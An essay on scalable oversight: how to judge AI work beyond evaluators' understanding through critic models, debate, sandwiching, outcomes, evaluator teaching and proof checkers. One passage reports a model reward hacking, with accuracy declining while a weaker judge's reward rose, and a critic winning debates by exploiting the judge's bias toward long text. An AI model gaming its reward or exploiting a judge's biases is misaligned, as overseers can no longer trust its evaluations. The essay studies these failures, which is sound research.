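Researchers usually test a model judge by checking how often it agrees with people. High agreement shows that the judge can predict people's verdicts, but not that it can detect anything they missed. The same problem arises when researchers validate scores for research reports against readers' preferences.

Suppose people label the better story in each of 100 pairs. In 20 pairs, they choose a story without realising that its ending is copied, and they would have chosen the other story had they known. One judge detects every copied ending and makes no mistakes, so it agrees with the labels on the other 80 pairs. A second judge detects none of the copying and otherwise makes the same choices as the people, so it agrees on all 100. A third also detects none of the copying and makes 20 mistakes on the other pairs, so it agrees on 80 as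 well.

The test ranks the judge that missed all the copying above the one that caught it, and it can't distinguish the most perceptive judge from the careless one.

GPT-4.1's macro F1 on HealthBench has the same limitation because it measures agreement with physicians. If two physicians disagree about an answer, the judge can match only one of them, even if it is more accurate than both. If both physicians miss an error, a judge that catches it scores lower.

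To show that a judge detects flaws the labelers missed, researchers need evidence besides the labels that those flaws exist. Farrow and colleagues had such evidence because they planted the errors themselves. Researchers could test fiction judges the same way, by replacing the endings of some stories with endings from little-known novels. But researchers can plant only the flaws they think of, so a judge that passes could still miss others.

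## Judging work that no available evaluator fully understands

A researcher who plants a wrong dose in a medical answer knows what a good judge should find. Judging is harder when the model that wrote the text knows more about the subject than any available evaluator. A patient with no doctor to ask is already in this position, as is a mathematician who has an afternoon to read a 199-page proof from a model.

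### Criticism from another model

Recognising a mistake is often easier than doing the work correctly. A patient couldn't write a leaflet about ramipril, but if someone points out that the dose is 5 mg on the first page and 50 mg on the third, the patient can see that something is wrong. A developer can therefore have a second model criticise a text, so that the evaluator only has to check the faults the second model lists.

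In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched those of a much stronger model 95.3% of the time. This raw percentage could be misleadingly high if most of the verdicts were the same.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

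To measure how much a critic misses, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven AI systems review the papers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026). The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. If the systems' misses had been independent, we would expect each error to be caught by at least one of them, so they must tend to miss some of the same errors.

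GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for each planted error it caught. Some of the other comments may have been right, since the original papers also had faults, but Litvak didn't check how many were.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues also measured false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had twelve systems review both the altered papers and clean copies. One system was their own, Skepthical, which fetches the cited papers and checks calculations with code. The table compares Skepthical with GPT-5.5, which they gave detailed instructions but no tools.

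| Papers | Reviewer | Citation errors caught | Numerical | Mathematical | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| Astrophysics | GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Machine learning | Skepthical | 53.3% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 76.7% |
| Machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 81.1% |

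Fetching the cited papers helped in astrophysics but not in machine learning, where the models' training seems to cover the literature already. Another system, Claude Code, could have fetched the astrophysics papers but never did. GPT-5.5 caught 68.9% of the astrophysics errors when given shorter instructions, which eliminated most of Skepthical's overall lead.

The choice of critic mattered more. Given a one-sentence prompt to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%.

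For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about clean papers were false alarms. But among complaints about mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A reader who can't do the mathematics would have trouble telling these false alarms from real errors. The exact figures are uncertain because Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics checker to decide which complaints were false.

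Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain:

real errors in total ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors found.

If a critic catches 70% of the planted errors and finds 14 real ones, there are probably about 20 real errors, including about six it missed. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Litvak considers a similar correction for each type of error and points out that it fails for types no system can catch, because the formula would divide by zero.

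### Debate before a weaker judge

A critic can be wrong, so it may help to let the criticised model respond. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. Two models argue for different answers, and a less capable judge chooses between them. Suppose one model attributes the patient's dry cough to a cold and the other attributes it to ramipril. The patient can't tell which is right, but the second model can cite the list of side effects in the packet. The patient can then answer an easier question, which is whether a dry cough is on that list.

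In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story the judges couldn't see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without a debate. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues ran debates on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and the judge wasn't consistently more accurate with a debate than when answering directly. Some of the gain in the first study therefore probably came from debaters quoting a text the judges couldn't see.

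Researchers often compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer and is right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement.

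The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after. If all 92 had answered by tossing a coin, about 46 would be right on average, and 53 or more would be right roughly one time in eleven. The debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but it didn't make these people reliable judges. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't statistically significant.

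Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the fall.

Whether a critic helps a judge may depend on what the critic knows and how the judge uses it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge the solution. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. This explanation is still a hypothesis because the study tested only five pairings.

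Debate could also make training safer when the judge is weaker than the model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a smaller Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

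This result required a limit on the length of the critiques. In early experiments without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge shared the common bias towards long text. The limit worked up to 150 words, but it also left the critic less room to explain a complicated error.

### Tests in which experts hold the answers

To test whether an aid helps people judge work beyond their knowledge, researchers need someone who knows the answers but takes no part in the judging. Ajeya Cotra proposed such tests in 2021. Researchers call them sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who use it and that of the experts who check the result. For the hospital leaflet, patients could look for mistakes with and without a model's help, and a pharmacist who had already marked the mistakes could score what they found.

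In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested people on exam questions and on questions about long passages they had too little time to read. People who could consult an unreliable chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or people without help.

Whether an aid helps overall depends on how often it is right and how people respond when it isn't. If it is right in a share s of cases,

change in accuracy = s × (gain when it is right) − (1 − s) × (loss when it is wrong).

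Suppose an aid raises people's accuracy by 15 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 30 when it is wrong. An aid that is right 80% of the time would then raise their accuracy by 6 points on average, but one that is right 60% of the time would lower it by 3.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found larger gains among people checking whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who hadn't responded. Reviewers caught most wrong recommendations, and they gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones they followed.

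*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's suggestions helped people a lot on the questions it had got right but not on the others, where they usually adopted a wrong answer. This pattern didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answer. Dividing a task may therefore help partly because it gives people less opportunity to copy the model.

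People can also ignore good advice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who read a debate while checking facts did no better than unaided people, even when the assistant had the right answer.

These tests need experts who already know the answers. When no one knows them, a developer has to assume that an aid that helped patients match a pharmacist will also help pharmacists judge something no pharmacist understands. That is risky because the mistakes may be of a different kind.

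### Waiting for outcomes

Sometimes nobody has to understand a piece of work to judge it, because its results show whether it succeeded. Yang and colleagues describe rewards based on results, such as the outcome of a game or a visible change in a computer system. A person who can't read code can still see whether a booking program booked the right train.

Outcomes are much harder to use when many things besides the text affect them. Suppose half of people with sore backs recover within four weeks on ordinary advice and 60% recover on better advice. A trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial this large is practical for comparing two standard leaflets, but not for scoring every answer a chatbot gives. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

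Outcomes are therefore more useful for checking evaluators than for replacing them. When the 43 researchers carried out ideas that experts had already rated, they provided evidence about how far to trust such ratings. A developer could test a critic the same way, by recording which of its objections to a sample of business plans turned out to matter.

Someone also has to choose what to measure. If a company counts every user who stops asking its chatbot about back pain as a success, it will include those who gave up on the chatbot and went to a doctor.

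### Teaching the evaluator

A developer could also try to reduce an evaluator's ignorance instead of working around it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in PNAS) with AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that corresponded to chess ideas, and kept those that were new compared with human games and that another network could learn.

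Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these ideas, along with the moves AlphaZero preferred. All four improved at solving such positions. The sample was very small, and practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that AlphaZero uses some ideas that are new to people and that they can learn.

Work that no evaluator fully understands is easier to judge in chess, because who wins doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. If a grandmaster doubts a strange sacrifice, they can play on from that position many times and count the results. AlphaZero also learned from wins and losses, so there was good reason to think its unfamiliar ideas were worth learning.

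Models that write stories are usually trained on people's preferences or another model's scores. If such a model handles rhythm in an unfamiliar way, its approach may be a discovery about prose or just something the training judges rated highly. A writer could learn the approach perfectly and still not know which, because a story has no win or loss to test it against.

### What a proof checker settles

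Mathematics has a standard of correctness even clearer than winning at chess. In a formal proof, every step is so small that a computer can check mechanically whether it follows from the previous ones. The person running the check doesn't need to understand the argument.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in November 2026 the company Axiom Math used AI to formalize the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no human had fully understood it. Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 of the published papers.

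A checker can verify that a proof supports its formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

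This comparison can be much easier than reading the proof. The 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for a mismatch.

They discussed the result's significance, originality and practical use separately. They called its significance unprecedented but saw no practical use for it. They were unsure how original it was, since the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. People who accept every line of the proof could disagree about any of these judgments.

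A correct proof can still teach its readers very little, and OpenAI also treats understanding as a separate job. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced further results on 26 October, OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Earlier that month, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it had promised to improve the explanations and citations in future papers.

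Importance depends partly on what people want to know. After OpenAI announced an earlier set of results in August, Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* about feeling the importance of these problems "in my bones". One concerned a subject Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. Mathematicians can give reasons for such feelings, such as what else would follow from a result. A computer can check whether those consequences do follow, but not whether they are worth caring about.

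### Using these methods on questions of taste

A complaint about a story often contains several claims, some easier to check than others. For example, a model can count how often images like laughter in a jar appear in a large collection of stories. But people who accept the count could still disagree about whether the image makes the story worse for someone who reads only that story, and there may be no further fact that a debate could reveal.

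The former flash fiction editor and the critic who replied debated the sentence about the hunger of the earth, and they settled what it could mean but not whether it was good.

Models can help find contradictions in a plot, which are among the more checkable faults in fiction. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) took a fact from the beginning of a story and had a model rewrite the rest as if that fact were false. They used 207 altered stories and 207 originals. English students correctly judged whether a story contained a contradiction 76% of the time, as did the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On stories averaging about 2,700 words, the best model was right 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. These models are now old, so current ones may do better.

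The models sometimes mistook magic in a fairy tale for an error, which the students rarely did. Even a real contradiction may not matter much, and a story without any can still be dull. Sclar and colleagues mention that Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson's war wound two different locations, and people still love the Sherlock Holmes stories.

Here, sandwiching can show only that an aid helps general readers predict editors' verdicts. Testing a model judge against people's labels has the same limitation.

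Debate is riskier for judging taste than for judging facts. If a debater lies about a medicine's side effects, the opponent can point to the packet, but if the two sides disagree about whether an ending is moving, the judge may choose whoever argues more skilfully. Elasky and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers and leave open whether their results extend to areas such as creative writing.

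Teaching is more promising because readers can try out what they have learned. A model could teach a randomly chosen group of readers to notice a pattern in the rhythm of some stories, and researchers could compare how much they and untrained readers enjoy reading over the following months. If the trained readers notice the rhythm reliably and enjoy more of what they read, they have gained something, even if they can't explain why the rhythm works. If they notice it but enjoy less of what they read, the training has made them harder to please.
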